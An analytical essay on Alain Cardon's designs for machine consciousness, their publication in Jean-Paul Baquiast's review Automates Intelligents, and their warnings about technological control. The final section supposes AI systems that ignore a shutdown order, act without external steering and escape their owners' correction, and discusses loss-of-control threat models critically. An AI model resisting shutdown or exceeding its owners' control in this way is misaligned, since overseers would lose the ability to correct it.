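# Alain Cardon, Jean-Paul Baquiast and the review Automates Intelligents

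## Cardon, Baquiast and what Automates Intelligents published

Alain Cardon is a French computer scientist who designs models of artificial consciousness, by which he means a computer system that generates representations of its situation, has intentions and experiences its own thoughts. He also warns about what such systems could do to their users. Jean-Paul Baquiast spent his early career in French government computing and later ran Automates Intelligents ("intelligent automata"), an online review that published and discussed Cardon's work. Cardon also wrote for academic journals and commercial publishers, but some of the texts that other researchers cite for his designs were published under the review's name alone. How far readers can rely on those texts depends partly on who the two men were and how the texts were published.

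### Two careers

The directory of RISC, a French national service for the cognitive sciences, lists Cardon as an associate researcher at LITIS, a computer science laboratory at the engineering school INSA Rouen. It describes his subject as the "artificialisation" of the mind through models and simulation. Theses.fr, the French catalogue of doctoral theses, lists more concrete keywords beside his name: distributed artificial intelligence, self-organising systems, fault tolerance and algorithms modelled on ants.

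These subjects share the idea of the agent, a small program that acts on its own and exchanges messages with others. Mano, Gleizes and Glize (2005), in *Résolution émergente et collective de problèmes par systèmes multi-agents*, define a multi-agent system as a large number of agents interacting in the same environment. Suppose that six colleagues want to arrange a meeting, and each has a calendar program that stores its owner's free hours. One program sends the others a proposal for Tuesday at ten. Two send back refusals, a third replies with Thursday afternoon, and after a few rounds of messages all six programs have entered the same hour, without a central program holding all six calendars. Engineers like this arrangement because it breaks up large problems. *Protection de la vie privée à base d'agents dans un système d'e-learning* (2014) explains that the designer divides a task into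 sub-problems, gives each to an independent agent and then coordinates their work. Cardon is interested in much larger populations of agents, which he calls massive multi-agent organisations, where the state of the system is carried by the agents' joint activity rather than by any single agent.

With Mhamed Itmi, a colleague at INSA Rouen, Cardon wrote a textbook on autonomous systems. Its chapters run from general questions of design to the "minimal self" of an autonomous system. In a journal article, *Des attracteurs et régulateurs en pathologie mentale*, Marchais and Cardon (2013) describe mental disorders through the flows of energy in a person's whole psychic system, which is Cardon's name for the organisation that produces thoughts. *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (Cardon, 2018), published in English by the scientific publisher ISTE, sets out an architecture for artificial consciousness.

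Baquiast came to computing as a civil servant. Baudot outlines his early career in a footnote to *La compatibilité des systèmes*, a history of how the French Interior Ministry adopted computers between 1966 and 1975. Baquiast graduated from Sciences Po in Paris with a thesis on the United States Department of Agriculture, took another degree in public law, and attended ENA, the school for senior civil servants, from 1960 to 1962. He then joined the Finance Ministry. In 1966 he became deputy for administrative questions at the Délégation à l'Informatique, the government office for computing policy, and he was still on its staff in September 1971.

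Officials in those years argued about who would control the data. A computer was then a large machine with a specialised staff, and planners wanted to record each piece of information once, at its source, and hold it in a common bank. Robert Galley, the first head of the Délégation, told a regional meeting in December 1967 that computing ought to bring life to regional bodies, but he admitted that careless use could stifle everything outside the centre. At a committee meeting in April 1969, Baquiast said that one could fear a tendency to concentrate computing if administrations used terminals to make their dealings with individuals easier. Baudot's history partly supports him. The integrated systems tended to reserve control and interpretation of the data for central authorities, while the local governments that supplied it had little reason to continue. Some systems worked while a prefect,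 the state's local representative, used his authority to collect the data, but decayed once he moved to another post.

Baquiast's single remark in a set of minutes does not amount to a theory of technological power, but he made it more than thirty years before the earliest of the Cardon texts below. He was talking about filing systems and terminals, not thinking machines.

By 2001 Cardon and Baquiast sat on the same committee. AFIA (2001), the French association for artificial intelligence, listed both in its November bulletin that year, in which Baquiast also took over the column on working groups. In an issue from 2002 or later, AFIA also listed Christophe Jacquemin, and the three names recur in its lists from 2005 or later. Baquiast and Cardon were therefore colleagues in a small national community before the review's name first appeared on one of Cardon's books. The committee lists do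 not show who edited the review with Baquiast or what part Jacquemin had in it.

### The texts

Researchers cite Automates Intelligents as they would a publishing house, giving a title, a year and the review's name. The dated citations come from two papers. *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat* (Sabah, 2022), an essay on a French artificial intelligence researcher who also wrote about machine consciousness, cites one work by Cardon. *Ethics of autonomous information systems towards an artificial thinking* (Colloc, 2017) cites two more.

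| Year | Title | Kind | Cited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | *Modéliser et concevoir une machine pensante* ("Modelling and designing a thinking machine") | Book | Sabah |
| 2011 | *Un modèle constructible de Système Psychique* ("A constructible model of a psychic system") | Probably a book | Colloc |
| 2013 | *Les systèmes de représentation et l'aptitude langagière* ("Systems of representation and the capacity for language") | Probably a book | Colloc |

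The two Cardon entries in Colloc's list are probably books, judging by the form of the citations. Colloc gives most journal articles a journal title and page numbers, but these entries have neither. They look just like his entry for an earlier book by Cardon, *Conscience artificielle et systèmes adaptatifs*, from the commercial publisher Eyrolles. A long essay posted on a website would look the same in such a list, though, so calling them books is a guess.

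All three titles concern the design of thinking machines. Neither Sabah nor Colloc cites an interview with Cardon, a review of one of his books, or his text on total control, *Vers le système de contrôle total* ("Towards the system of total control"). The record therefore shows only that the review published at least these three works under his name, and it gives little idea of what the review usually published. It also lacks the review's founding date, usual format and rules for choosing texts. The first dated use of the review's name on a work by Cardon is from 2003, but the review may have begun well before then.

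### One book or two?

Sources give different subtitles, publishers and dates for the first title in the table. Sabah gives the subtitle as "Approche constructible de la conscience artificielle" and credits the work to Automates Intelligents, Paris, 2003. In *Agent-Based Perception of an Environment in an Emergency Situation*, Serin, Bertelle and colleagues (2008) cite the same main title with a shorter subtitle, "approche de la conscience artificielle", and credit it to the Paris publisher Vuibert, 2004. Cardon himself has cited the book as Vuibert, 2004. The Vuibert book therefore almost certainly exists, but it is less clear what Sabah's entry refers to.

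The review may have published a first version in 2003 and Vuibert a revised one in 2004. Or Automates Intelligents may have been a series at Vuibert, which Sabah mistakenly listed as the publisher.

The date does not help much, because citations of the same book can disagree by a year. Colloc dates Cardon's Eyrolles book to 2000 and Cardon dates it to 1999, which is no reason to infer two editions. A book printed late in one year often carries the next year on its title page. Sabah gives "Paris" as the place of publication, which slightly favours the series, since a place of publication is more natural for a printed book than for a web page.

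The subtitle suggests the opposite. A series name would explain the change of publisher, but not why the word "constructible" would be on the cover. That word is Cardon's own and appears again in the 2011 title, so Sabah is unlikely to have invented it. He may have copied it from an earlier version or mixed the later title into the earlier one. Sabah was also well placed to know, since he had edited AFIA's bulletin for several years up to 2001 and sat on its committee with both men, but he was writing nearly twenty years after the event.

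The review probably published an earlier version before the Vuibert edition, since this explains more of the differences and assumes fewer mistakes, but the evidence favours it only slightly. A catalogue record made from the physical book, with its series statement and legal deposit date, would settle the question. Until someone produces one, the safe citation is Vuibert, 2004. The answer also affects the review's standing. If the first explanation is right, a commercial house took up a text that Baquiast had already published, so a second editor judged it worth printing. If the second is right, there was only one decision to publish, and the review's name on the book adds nothing to Vuibert's.

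### What an editor's choice is worth

In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to researchers in the same field and uses their reports to decide whether to publish it. For example, the November 2001 AFIA bulletin carried a call for papers for a knowledge engineering conference in Rouen. Three members of the programme committee, usually two specialists in the topic and one non-specialist, would read each submission, and authors would then have five weeks to prepare a final text. In an editor-run publication, the editor decides alone or with a few colleagues. AFIA's own bulletin worked more like this. AFIA invited any contribution of general interest to the bulletin's readers, reserved the right to refuse what went against the bulletin's spirit, and stated that authors alone were responsible for their signed articles.

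In the same issue, Pitrat argued vigorously against referees. He distinguished two ways of selecting papers. The "conjunctive" method rejects a paper if it is bad on any one important point, which is how one should judge the safety of a nuclear power station. Under the "disjunctive" method, being good on one important point is enough, and Pitrat thought research needed this method because it depends on new ideas. He complained that journals and conferences in artificial intelligence leaned heavily towards the first, accepting many papers with no serious fault but little substance, and rejecting original ones that were badly written or left fair questions open. The article that had influenced him most in ten years had been rejected by every journal its author tried.

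Pitrat also explained why referees behave this way. A referee who accepts a doubtful paper loses credit with colleagues, but nobody ever identifies the referees who blocked a paper that proved fundamental years later. Electronic journals could take more risks because they have no printing costs. He even imagined researchers posting all their papers on their own sites, without any selection, and specialists using their sites to promote the ones they liked.

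That nearly describes an online review run by an enthusiast, and it is the best defence of one. It also suits Cardon's subject. Sabah recalls that artificial intelligence researchers avoided consciousness for many years because they thought it too vague for scientific study, and Cardon, with his large and strange design for a conscious machine, is the sort of author Pitrat expected referees to fail.

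But Pitrat was arguing about which work deserves to be read, not whether it should be believed. His scheme also depends on the promoters being specialists in the field. Baquiast was trained in law and administration, and however widely he read later, he approved technical texts as an informed and sympathetic layman. He had also sat on a committee with the man whose work he was choosing. Such ties are common in small fields and not improper, but they make his choice weaker evidence than a stranger's would be.

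Publication in Automates Intelligents shows roughly when Cardon held the views in a text, and that one attentive reader thought them worth circulating. It doesn't show whether anyone checked the reasoning, asked to see a program run or made Cardon answer an objection. Referees don't always do these things either, but they are supposed to try, and an author who wants to be published has to reply to them.

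This difference matters for Colloc's paper, which argues that engineers can now design autonomous information systems with an artificial psyche. In support, Colloc cites the two texts from Automates Intelligents, Cardon's Eyrolles book, and a doctoral thesis that M. Camus defended at the University of Paris VI in 2007. Of these four works, only the thesis certainly had to satisfy examiners, and its title describes a self-adaptive system for controlling robots or software, which is much less than a mind. Colloc nonetheless concludes that conscious systems able to think are imminent. To support that conclusion, he needs both a coherent design and a machine that someone has built and tested.

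## Cardon's design for an artificial consciousness and the evidence for it

Cardon bases his design on the idea, set out in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, that a thought is a pattern of activity across a great many small components. The pattern holds together for an instant while the system takes it in, then turns into the next one. The machine therefore has to build each thought afresh, partly from traces of earlier ones, rather than look it up in a store. Cardon rejects the conventional program as a model of thinking. Such a program moves through states that its programmer laid down in advance, as a cash machine does when it takes a card, checks the code and pays out.

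*Vers une technologie de la conscience ?* ("Towards a technology of consciousness?"), a 2013 paper by a working group of the Académie des technologies, identifies two hypotheses behind Cardon's 2003 book. The first is that a machine can compute thought, and the second is that thought requires a physical body that interacts with its surroundings. Cardon bases the second on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's view that an organism can think only if it constantly feels emotions about the state and posture of its body. He also replies to three doubts about the first. Some people object on religious grounds. Others suspect that thought depends on continuous matter or time, which a digital machine can only approximate. The third doubt is that thought, even if it consists of separate, countable steps, may be too complex for existing computers.

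### From an obstacle to a thought

Suppose a wheeled robot is crossing a storeroom to its charging dock and runs into a cardboard box that was not there the day before. Cardon does not use this example, but it illustrates the steps he describes.

The robot's wheels, motors, battery and cameras are its physical base. For each part, the software keeps a record of its function, its state and the other parts it works with. Another software layer treats all these records as one body. Cardon calls the result corporeity, the system's representation of its physical parts as its own body. In *Les nouveaux systèmes autonomes*, their 2016 textbook, Cardon and Itmi say they want to build a "proto-self", a software layer that continually represents the system's own condition and forms intentions from it. When the bumper touches the box and the left wheel slows, the software registers a change both in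 the room and in the robot's body.

These readings activate agents, each of which carries a small piece of meaning, such as "close", "upright surface", "left wheel slow", "dock ahead" or "battery low". Cardon and Itmi's agents are simpler than those of many designers, who give every agent its own beliefs, desires and intentions. Cardon and Itmi expect beliefs and desires to appear only as patterns in the whole population, so no single agent in the robot believes that there is a box. Agents that exchange many messages form active groups, and these join into larger groups. "Close", "upright surface" and "left wheel slow" might form a group that stands for something blocking the left side, while "dock ahead" and "battery low" form a rival group.

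A large population of agents produces too many messages for any program to follow one by one. Cardon therefore adds a second population, the morphological agents, which measure the activity of the first and describe it as a shape. Morphological control steers the agents by reading this overall shape and acting on it. In *Massive multi-agent systems control*, Campagne, Cardon and colleagues compare the idea to phase space, the abstract space in which physicists plot the possible states of a system. A swinging pendulum, for instance, becomes a point whose coordinates are its position and speed. The shape of the robot's activity shows only which groups of agents are growing, which dominate and which oppose each other, with no labels for boxes or docks. Before the collision it might be one broad, steady mass, and just afterwards a small cluster would swell at its edge.

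Regulators then strengthen some groups more than others. One regulator, tied to avoiding damage, might strengthen the groups related to contact, while another, tied to the need for energy, strengthens those related to the dock. The groups also influence the regulators, and Cardon calls this two-way influence coactivity. Without it, the regulators would simply control the groups, and Cardon would have to explain how the regulators themselves think.

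When the activity settles for a moment, the resulting pattern is the system's current representation. In the robot it might correspond to "something is blocking my left side and there is room on the right", though the words are only a translation. Other components examine the pattern while it is still active, and what they find affects the robot's next intention. Since the pattern includes the robot's corporeity, the system registers the box as an obstacle to itself. Cardon describes this examination as the system feeling its thought.

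Finally, the system stores the form of the activity, which Cardon calls a memory of conformations, as opposed to a memory of components. If part of the pattern recurs a week later, when the robot meets a chair, the system can rebuild something like the whole pattern and adapt it. But this probably means an engineer could not open the memory and read what the robot had learned.

This sequence is coherent, but it leaves the hardest engineering choices open: what the morphological agents measure, how long a pattern must last to count as settled, and which shapes the regulators should favor. A poor choice on any of these could leave the robot pushing at the box indefinitely.

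### How the design changed

Cardon's basic idea, that consciousness is an organisation from which forms of thought emerge, appeared before the books in a 91-page laboratory report, *Les systèmes adaptatifs à architecture d'agents dynamiques* (Cardon, 1998). The 2003 book turned this idea into an architecture with separate populations for meaning and for shape. It also distinguished core consciousness, in which the system perceives itself taking in the world, from extended consciousness, in which it places itself in time. Cardon thought that building the system would require a sophisticated robot and a massively parallel computer.

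Campagne and colleagues also list this book in their references, with Editions Automates Intelligents as the publisher and March 2003 as the date. Cardon was one of the paper's authors and presumably knew who had published him, so the much more likely explanation now is that the review published an earlier version before Vuibert did.

In 2006 Cardon applied the design to the behaviour of autonomous robots and gave more space to artificial emotions. He kept the two halves of the design. The first uses symbols and concepts to represent the robot in its environment, and the second represents the first geometrically. The robot was also to apprehend its own body through this geometry.

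Cardon and Itmi widened the idea of a body in their 2016 textbook. Their examples of a physical base include a house full of connected appliances, a rocket's guidance system and a city's traffic. This makes the design more useful to engineers, but it fits poorly with the argument from Damasio. A traffic network has sensors and parts it must keep working, but it is hard to say what its posture would be, or why a blocked junction should matter to it as an injury matters to an animal. If any network of monitored equipment counts as a body, the second hypothesis of 2003 rules out very little.

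By 2018 Cardon was basing his software design on the human mind. *Au-delà de l’intelligence artificielle*, the French version of *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, borrows Freud's division of the psyche. The artificial system has a non-conscious, a preconscious and a conscious part, and a fourth element, the "nappe organisationnelle" or organisational layer, unites them. Cardon offers two models of the human psyche. One separates the components that carry meaning from those that control them, much as in 2003, and the other merges the two into what he calls generating forms. His chapter on the computer version adds sections on affective states, the feeling of existing and the sense of time. That version still has separate regulator agents, so the merged model seems to be his account of the brain more than a plan for programmers.

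In 2013, before either of these books, Cardon and the psychiatrist Pierre Marchais applied much the same vocabulary to mental disorder. They describe attractors as controllers that can become autonomous and distort the activity around them, weakening the system's regulation. If the robot's avoidance of contact escaped control in this way, it might refuse to enter any storeroom, which would look a little like a phobia. Marchais and Cardon associate neuroses, including phobias and obsessions, with surface faults in the system, and psychoses with faults in the general loop that regulates it. They avoid claiming that the clinical phenomena and the computing concepts are identical. The comparison may help clinicians describe how one disorder turns into another, but it is weak evidence for the design, because a vocabulary this flexible could describe almost any disorder after the fact. It would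 be stronger evidence if it predicted something psychiatrists did not already know.

### Fifty agents in a simulation

One component of the design, morphological control, did reach the experimental stage. Jean-Charles Campagne, who completed a doctoral thesis on multi-agent systems and morphology at the University of Paris 6 in September 2005, worked with Cardon and two researchers at the University of Tokyo to test it on a simulated population.

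Their agents live on energy, which they draw from a shared environment or request from one another. If an agent refuses a request, the two fight and both lose energy, though the attacker loses less. An agent disappears if its energy falls below zero and copies itself if it collects enough. The population therefore rises and falls, and Campagne and colleagues wanted to keep it near 50, and between 40 and 60.

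The system controls the population by measuring its agents and working back from a desired measurement to changes in them. Each agent *i* reports a number *v*ᵢ, which in this experiment is its energy. A morphological agent turns these numbers into a histogram, centred on the average and scaled so that histograms from different moments are comparable. A third kind of agent, the analysis agent, learns which histograms accompany a population within the limits and which accompany one outside them. When the population goes outside the limits, the system calculates the difference between the current histogram and a good one, and prompts the agents to change their *v*ᵢ accordingly. An agent cannot set its energy directly, so it adjusts its "eagerness", the setting that governs how readily it attacks, which in turn changes its energy.

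The team ran 500 tests without control but only 200 with it, because the controlled runs took longer to compute. They scored each 1,000-cycle run by adding up how far the population was outside the limits in each cycle. Control improved the system's behaviour in 85 per cent of cases and made it worse in the rest. Campagne and colleagues suggest that in the bad cases the analysis agent did not encounter useful shapes early on, and so learned incorrectly. In some runs, control succeeded although fewer than half of the agents followed the recommendations.

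That last result is the most encouraging for Cardon, since a method that needs every agent to obey would be useless in a very large population. The experiment also shows that a crude description of a population, with no information about what any agent is doing, can be enough to steer it. But the analysis agent could also count the population directly, and a much simpler controller could have used that count alone, raising eagerness when there were more than 60 agents and lowering it when there were fewer than 40. The team compared morphological control with no control, so their results don't show that the shapes achieved anything the count alone could not have.

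Fifty agents are also very few for a theory of massive organisations. The simulated agents compete for energy but have no body to represent, no obstacle to interpret and no past thoughts to rebuild. The experiment therefore covers the third step of the robot's encounter and a simple version of the fourth.

No one appears to have published a test of the whole design. In 2016 Cardon and Itmi wrote that their models could be implemented with the technology of the day, and left it to the scientific community to decide whether to do so. Lack of money may be part of the reason. The working group of the Académie des technologies noted that a European research programme had invited projects on machine consciousness and then funded none. The group suggested a budget of some tens of millions of euros over ten years. But lack of money would not explain the absence of a smaller demonstration, such as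 a test in one room comparing a robot controlled by a few thousand agents with one running an ordinary obstacle-avoidance program.

### The French working group's assessment

In *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat*, Sabah names Cardon, Anceau, Pitrat and himself among a few French computer scientists who took up the subject of consciousness while metaphysical ideas about human uniqueness held others back.

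Sabah also co-chaired the working group that assessed the 2003 book. Its members admired the book's scope and courage and called its proposals concrete and solid, but found it difficult in places and sometimes insufficiently justified. Cardon generally persuaded them that his components would be enough to produce the faculties he described, but he did not always show that those components were necessary. A design that is sufficient for thinking can still contain many unnecessary parts, and only experiments that remove parts would identify them.

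The group then combined Cardon's design with two others. His generator of thoughts would come first, turning perceptions into emotions and thoughts suited to the situation. Sabah's CARAMEL, a model of language understanding, would direct attention to some of these, and Pitrat's rules would solve explicit problems. In the storeroom, Cardon's part would produce the alarm and the sense of a blocked path, and Pitrat's might work out the route round the box.

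The group judged the combination against five requirements that Aleksander and Dunmall had proposed for a conscious agent. The agent must represent its environment, choose what to attend to, imagine things it does not perceive, use what it imagines to plan, and have emotional states that evaluate its plans. The group expected its model to meet the first and last requirements fully and the others in part. It also expected the model to show every sign on a list of signs of consciousness in animals except lying, which the group thought the programmers should forbid.

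These expectations concerned a machine that did not exist. The group admitted that they rested more on intuition than on formal demonstration and called for many experiments. Ten years later, Sabah still described the synthesis as entirely theoretical. Its three parts had also been developed to different extents. Pitrat had worked with his own problem-solving program for more than twenty years and Sabah had partly implemented CARAMEL, but only the experiment on fifty agents clearly tests part of Cardon's design.

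The group was not a disinterested judge either. Sabah's model was one of the three in the synthesis, and he had communicated Cardon's 2006 article to the journal that published it. The academy's quality committee reviews a text of this kind and the assembly debates it, but the members do not vote on it, and the academy treats it as the responsibility of its authors. The favourable opinion of Cardon's work therefore comes largely from a small circle of researchers who already thought the project worthwhile, though it is to their credit that they were willing to state its weaknesses.

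### Whether the system would feel anything

An engineer could accept the whole design and still doubt that the finished machine would be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers separates the "easy" problems of consciousness, such as how a system takes in information, directs its attention and reports its own states, from the "hard" problem of why any of this comes with felt experience. He argues that explaining every function would still leave the hard problem unsolved. *Robots React, but Can They Feel?* applies a similar distinction to emotion in robots. Fear spurs an animal to act and reorganises its thinking. An engineer can give a robot a state that does the same job, but whether the robot feels anything in that state is a separate question. When the storeroom robot hits the box, its regulators may shift, its plans may change and its memory may keep the event, yet the robot may feel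 nothing.

Cardon does not address this objection directly in the opening chapter of *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, but his account of consciousness implies an answer. "A conscious event is therefore an organizational act", he writes, and this act puts the system's components into a global state that the system can experience. For Cardon, having an idea means constructing a representation and feeling that construction in a single process. He would therefore presumably deny that anyone could build the complete organisation without the feeling.

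Cardon may use "experience" to mean only that some components examine the current pattern and that the result changes what the system does next. In that case a programmer can build it, but Chalmers would say that Cardon has solved an easy problem and called it the hard one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thinks that nothing remains to be explained once the functions are explained, could defend Cardon. Cardon would then need Dennett's arguments as well as his own architecture, and he would have to accept that the "feeling of existing" in his 2018 design is only a way of processing information.

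If he means felt experience in the ordinary sense, the definition assumes what it should explain. It has the components enter a state that the system can experience, but gives no reason why that organisation should produce experience when others do not. The replies that the working group found in the 2003 book do not help, because they deal with religion, continuous matter and complexity, and Chalmers's argument depends on none of these. Chalmers can grant that a computer might carry out every function of a human mind and still ask why it would feel anything.

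The working group treated another theory more strictly. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird had compared consciousness to a computer's operating system, which supervises many processes at once and, in his version, has a model of itself. The group found this extraordinary, because operating systems had run for fifty years without any sign of consciousness. Cardon can reply that ordinary operating systems lack the bodies, emotions and shifting populations of agents that he specifies. But his theory then depends on a machine that nobody has built, and building it might not settle the matter.

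The group concluded that only the machine could say whether it was conscious, because experience is subjective. But a report from Cardon's robot would be hard to use as evidence. His design includes a capacity for language and components that represent the system's own condition, so a robot that worked as he intended could report that it had felt the collision whether or not it had felt anything.

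## The warning about total control and Baquiast's view of technological power

Cardon's warning applies even if machines feel nothing, since a system that only behaved as though it wanted something could still coerce people. In the introduction to his 2018 book, he begins with phones and tablets, which already contact distant systems on their own, give users advice they didn't ask for and refine a profile of what each user buys. He thinks people are wrong to still see themselves as the designers and supervisors of such machines. In the French edition, *Au-delà de l’intelligence artificielle*, he writes that the user is not *sur* (on) the tablet but *chez* the tablet, the word for being at someone else's home. The English edition has "in the device's native environment", which loses the suggestion that the owner has become a guest.

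Cardon then goes much further, saying that designers could give any system with a processor and a memory intentions, desires and needs, along with the ability to "envelop" its users in procedures they can no longer control. The English edition uses "inundate", which suggests only that there are too many procedures, while "envelop" implies that users cannot avoid them. That meaning is closer to the title of another of his texts, *Vers le système de contrôle total*, which suggests a networked system that continuously observes people and directs what they do.

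### The argument in three steps

The warning works as an argument with three premises:

1. Designers can give networked computers intentions, desires and needs.
2. Computers of this kind can surround people with procedures that those people no longer control.
3. Whoever directs the procedures, whether the system's owner or the system itself, then has power over those people.

Cardon states the first two in the introduction. He doesn't state the third there, but without it he would be warning about an inconvenience.

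The French military researcher de Boisboissel would reject the first premise. In *Conscience artificielle et monde militaire* (2019), he argues that a machine has no living physiology and can only imitate its effects. Hunger becomes an energy level below a threshold, and tiredness becomes a prediction of breakdown based on hours of use. But imitation is enough for the warning. A robot that heads for its charging dock whenever its battery is low may knock over a child on the way, whether or not it feels hungry. The first premise can therefore be weakened to the claim that designers can make computers pursue goals persistently. The warning then no longer depends on machine consciousness, but the danger also doesn't require Cardon's architecture.

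The second premise needs more support, because people can switch off a single phone. Devices could envelop people only if many of them worked together and people depended on them. Cardon and Itmi provide some of this support in *Les nouveaux systèmes autonomes*, where they write that their systems communicate with each other by nature and will tend to unite into one vast "meta" system. They present this as a property of the design, not as a danger. Colloc adds in *Ethics of autonomous information systems towards an artificial thinking* that an artificial consciousness, with no ancestors or childhood, would start with an empty memory but could use the Internet and big data to acquire an enormous store of human knowledge and experience at once. Colloc treats this as compensation for the missing childhood. It would also give a new system a great deal of information about people who knew almost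 nothing about it.

People can lose control without anyone else gaining it. Suppose a bank's fraud software freezes a woman's card because a telephone company's records show her old address. The bank clerk cannot override the software, and the telephone company will not change the address until she pays a fee with the card. She has lost control of her money, but neither company wanted this or benefits from it. The third premise assumes that someone or something is directing the procedures, and Cardon would have to show that separately.

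### A house that runs itself

Part of the trouble is that "control" can describe very different relationships. Suppose that Cardon and Itmi's software runs the boiler, locks and lights of a connected house, one of their own examples of a physical base, as parts of one body. When the software adjusts the boiler, a machine is regulating its own parts. If the manufacturer runs the same software in ten thousand houses and turns down the heating of any household that cancels its subscription, an owner is controlling a population through a machine. If the manufacturer orders a shutdown and the software keeps the boiler on because it has developed a desire for warmth, the machine is acting beyond its owner's control.

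*Les nouveaux systèmes autonomes* openly calls for self-regulation. Cardon and Itmi want the software to have total control of its physical parts "sans aucun pilotage externe" (without any external steering). This can be harmless, just as a person whose body regulates its own temperature can still obey traffic laws. Cardon and Itmi also contrast their systems with remotely piloted drones, so they may only mean that nobody should have to operate the machine from moment to moment. An owner could still choose its task and switch it off.

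Their other aims are harder to reconcile with the warning. They want the systems to act on their own desires and behave as they like. An engineer who gives a system desires and removes outside control also removes the usual way of correcting a bad desire.

Their wide definition of a body, which covers even a city's traffic, makes this worse. If the roads and signals are the system's body, it regulates its own parts by deciding who waits and who moves. A driver it holds at a junction for twenty minutes is, in effect, inside the machine. Keeping its parts in order would give the system power over people even if it didn't want that power. On this definition, the 2016 design goal comes very close to what Cardon warned about two years later.

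The 2016 introduction contains a reply of sorts, which is that the systems are to do as they like only within the limits of a "socialité bien partagée", a well-shared social life. Cardon and Itmi treat this as obvious and name no component that would enforce it. Professor Dominique Lambert, whom de Boisboissel quotes at length, explains why enforcing it would be difficult. A programmer can make a system check whether it has satisfied certain rules, but moral judgement also requires someone to interpret the act, its context and the intention behind it, and sometimes to depart from the rules to preserve their spirit. No further rule can specify when to do that. For example, the house might have a rule against opening the door at night to anyone without a key, and would then have to decide whether to let in a neighbour who had come running because the kitchen was on fire.

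A machine might learn to interpret situations without a complete set of rules, so Lambert's point does not settle the matter. But Cardon and Itmi would then be relying on the machine's own judgement to limit the machine, and the warning is about machines whose judgement people cannot correct.

### Baquiast's smiling predators

In *Sciences et technologies*, an essay on the coming decades for a journal of political psychology, Baquiast (2015) describes a loss of control that requires no conscious machine. He starts with the traces people leave on telephone networks and the Internet, which together form a digital double of each person. Connected objects and location records add to these traces. Companies and agencies take some of this information without people's knowledge, and people hand over the rest in the hope of being noticed. Software then uses it to pick out interesting individuals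 or to estimate how a group will behave.

Servers and software on this scale are expensive, so the first users Baquiast names are government intelligence services, such as the American National Security Agency (NSA), whose surveillance Edward Snowden had recently exposed. He then adds Google, Facebook, YouTube and Microsoft, calls them "prédateurs souriants" (smiling predators) and accuses them of shutting people into a "digital gulag", a phrase he credits to other observers.

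"Gulag" is too strong for a service that people can leave, and Baquiast confuses the issue by including those who consent. He has a better case where people cannot easily leave. Closing a Facebook account, for example, does not affect the location records from someone's phone or the data from her car. He also weakens his case by claiming that all these exchanges are now accessible to everyone. If that were true, citizens could watch the NSA as easily as it could watch them. He is more convincing when he argues that the traces give power mainly to organisations that can afford to store and analyse them.

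So far, Baquiast's argument is Cardon's third premise with the owners named. But Baquiast also thinks that the owners are giving up decisions to their software. His clearest example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares without a person approving each trade. He thinks the same is probably happening in defence and security, because people cannot work through all the data from surveillance cameras, and he expects medicine to follow. In this account, an organisation collects more data than its staff can read, keeps collecting, and lets the software choose what matters. Nobody has to give a machine desires, or even decide to hand over authority. This is a more plausible route to the loss of control than Cardon's, because each step is easy and looks sensible to the manager who takes it.

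Baquiast expects these technologies to become autonomous fairly soon and perhaps to escape ordinary political control. Yet in his conclusion he objects to the common claim that machines will soon surpass humans. People who make it forget, he writes, that humans have developed together with their tools since some australopithecines, early relatives of modern humans, first used them. Humans and technologies form mixed units, which he calls anthropotechnical systems. Human and technological causes evolve side by side within each unit, and Darwinian competition between the units shapes the world.

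An intelligence agency would presumably be one such unit, made up of its analysts, budget, cameras and software. The analysts rely on the software to find suspects. They ask for more cameras because the software works better with more data, and the agency hires people who are good at using the software. After ten years the agency may be doing things that no director chose. This helps with the gap in Cardon's third premise by explaining how an organisation could gain power over people without any single person or machine directing the whole.

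Baquiast doesn't spell it out, but his picture of competition also implies that restraint is difficult, because an agency that gave up its cameras would still have rivals that kept theirs.

The theory is too loose to take much further, though. Darwinian selection requires units that vary, pass on their features and differ in how many successors they leave. Baquiast does not explain what counts as one unit, or what its offspring would be. A tax inspector with a Google phone, for example, seems to belong to at least two units. Baquiast can also explain the outcome by competition whether an agency grows or a parliament closes it, so his theory does not help a parliament judge whether closing the agency is worth attempting.

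In 1969, Baquiast worried that terminals would concentrate computing in central administrations, but officials could at least decide where to put the machines and the files. In his 2015 essay, he identifies no one who could respond in a similar way.

### Whether the danger needs a conscious machine

Baquiast does not mention Cardon in the essay, but both men think that ordinary devices have already weakened people's control over their own affairs, and they expect machines that think.

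Cardon, who designs conscious machines, thinks the danger increases once machines have intentions. Baquiast, his publisher, is optimistic about such machines and worries instead about spies and advertisers with good statistics. He imagines populations of robots that, once people allow them real independence, develop thought and even artificial consciousness, with cultures as capable as human ones and probably more original. He thinks this would be especially valuable in exploring space.

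The surveillance that Baquiast attributes to the NSA supports his emphasis more than Cardon's. It does not meet the first premise, because the intentions belong to the agency and the software only sorts and predicts. It meets the second in part, because people cannot inspect or correct what the agency holds on them, but watching people is not the same as directing what they do. It meets the third as far as the owner is concerned, but Baquiast says only that the software itself "probably" takes decisions. A military network that de Boisboissel considers comes closer to the second premise. He writes that if machines were to take account of what others on the battlefield were doing, a distant server would have to collect data from every soldier and piece of equipment, and the people on the ground would give up the initiative to a higher level of computation. He reaches this conclusion while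 denying that machines can be conscious at all, so Cardon's second premise can hold without his first.

### Who could prevent it

As a remedy, Cardon wants people to settle what artificial consciousness is for before anyone develops and operates it, or else to justify not building it. In 2016, he and Itmi had left that choice to the scientific community, which was also to decide whether to release the systems to society, for uses that the two men hoped would be truly ethical. Baquiast proposes no remedy in his essay. He ends by saying that competition between anthropotechnical systems shapes the world for better and for worse.

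Choosing the uses would help against a bad owner, but much less against a machine with desires of its own. A city council might approve a traffic system solely to shorten ambulance journeys. If the system can form new desires, the council's approval is a poor guide to what the system will be doing five years later. The council would need a way to overrule the system from outside, and Cardon and Itmi would have to make clear that "no external steering" still allows one.

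Scientists may also be the wrong people to appeal to. Baquiast expects robots to appear wherever they bring their owners profit or power unavailable by other means. The organisations he names employ scientists without needing the profession's consent. If most researchers refused to build such a system, an intelligence service could hire the rest.

Cardon's decision to publish his designs seems at odds with his request for restraint, since anyone who wants to build a total-control system can buy his books. In his defence, secrecy would leave the assessment of such designs to the organisations most likely to misuse them, whereas publication let the working group of the Académie des technologies examine and criticise his. He may also have revealed less than he thinks, because he leaves so many of the engineering choices open.

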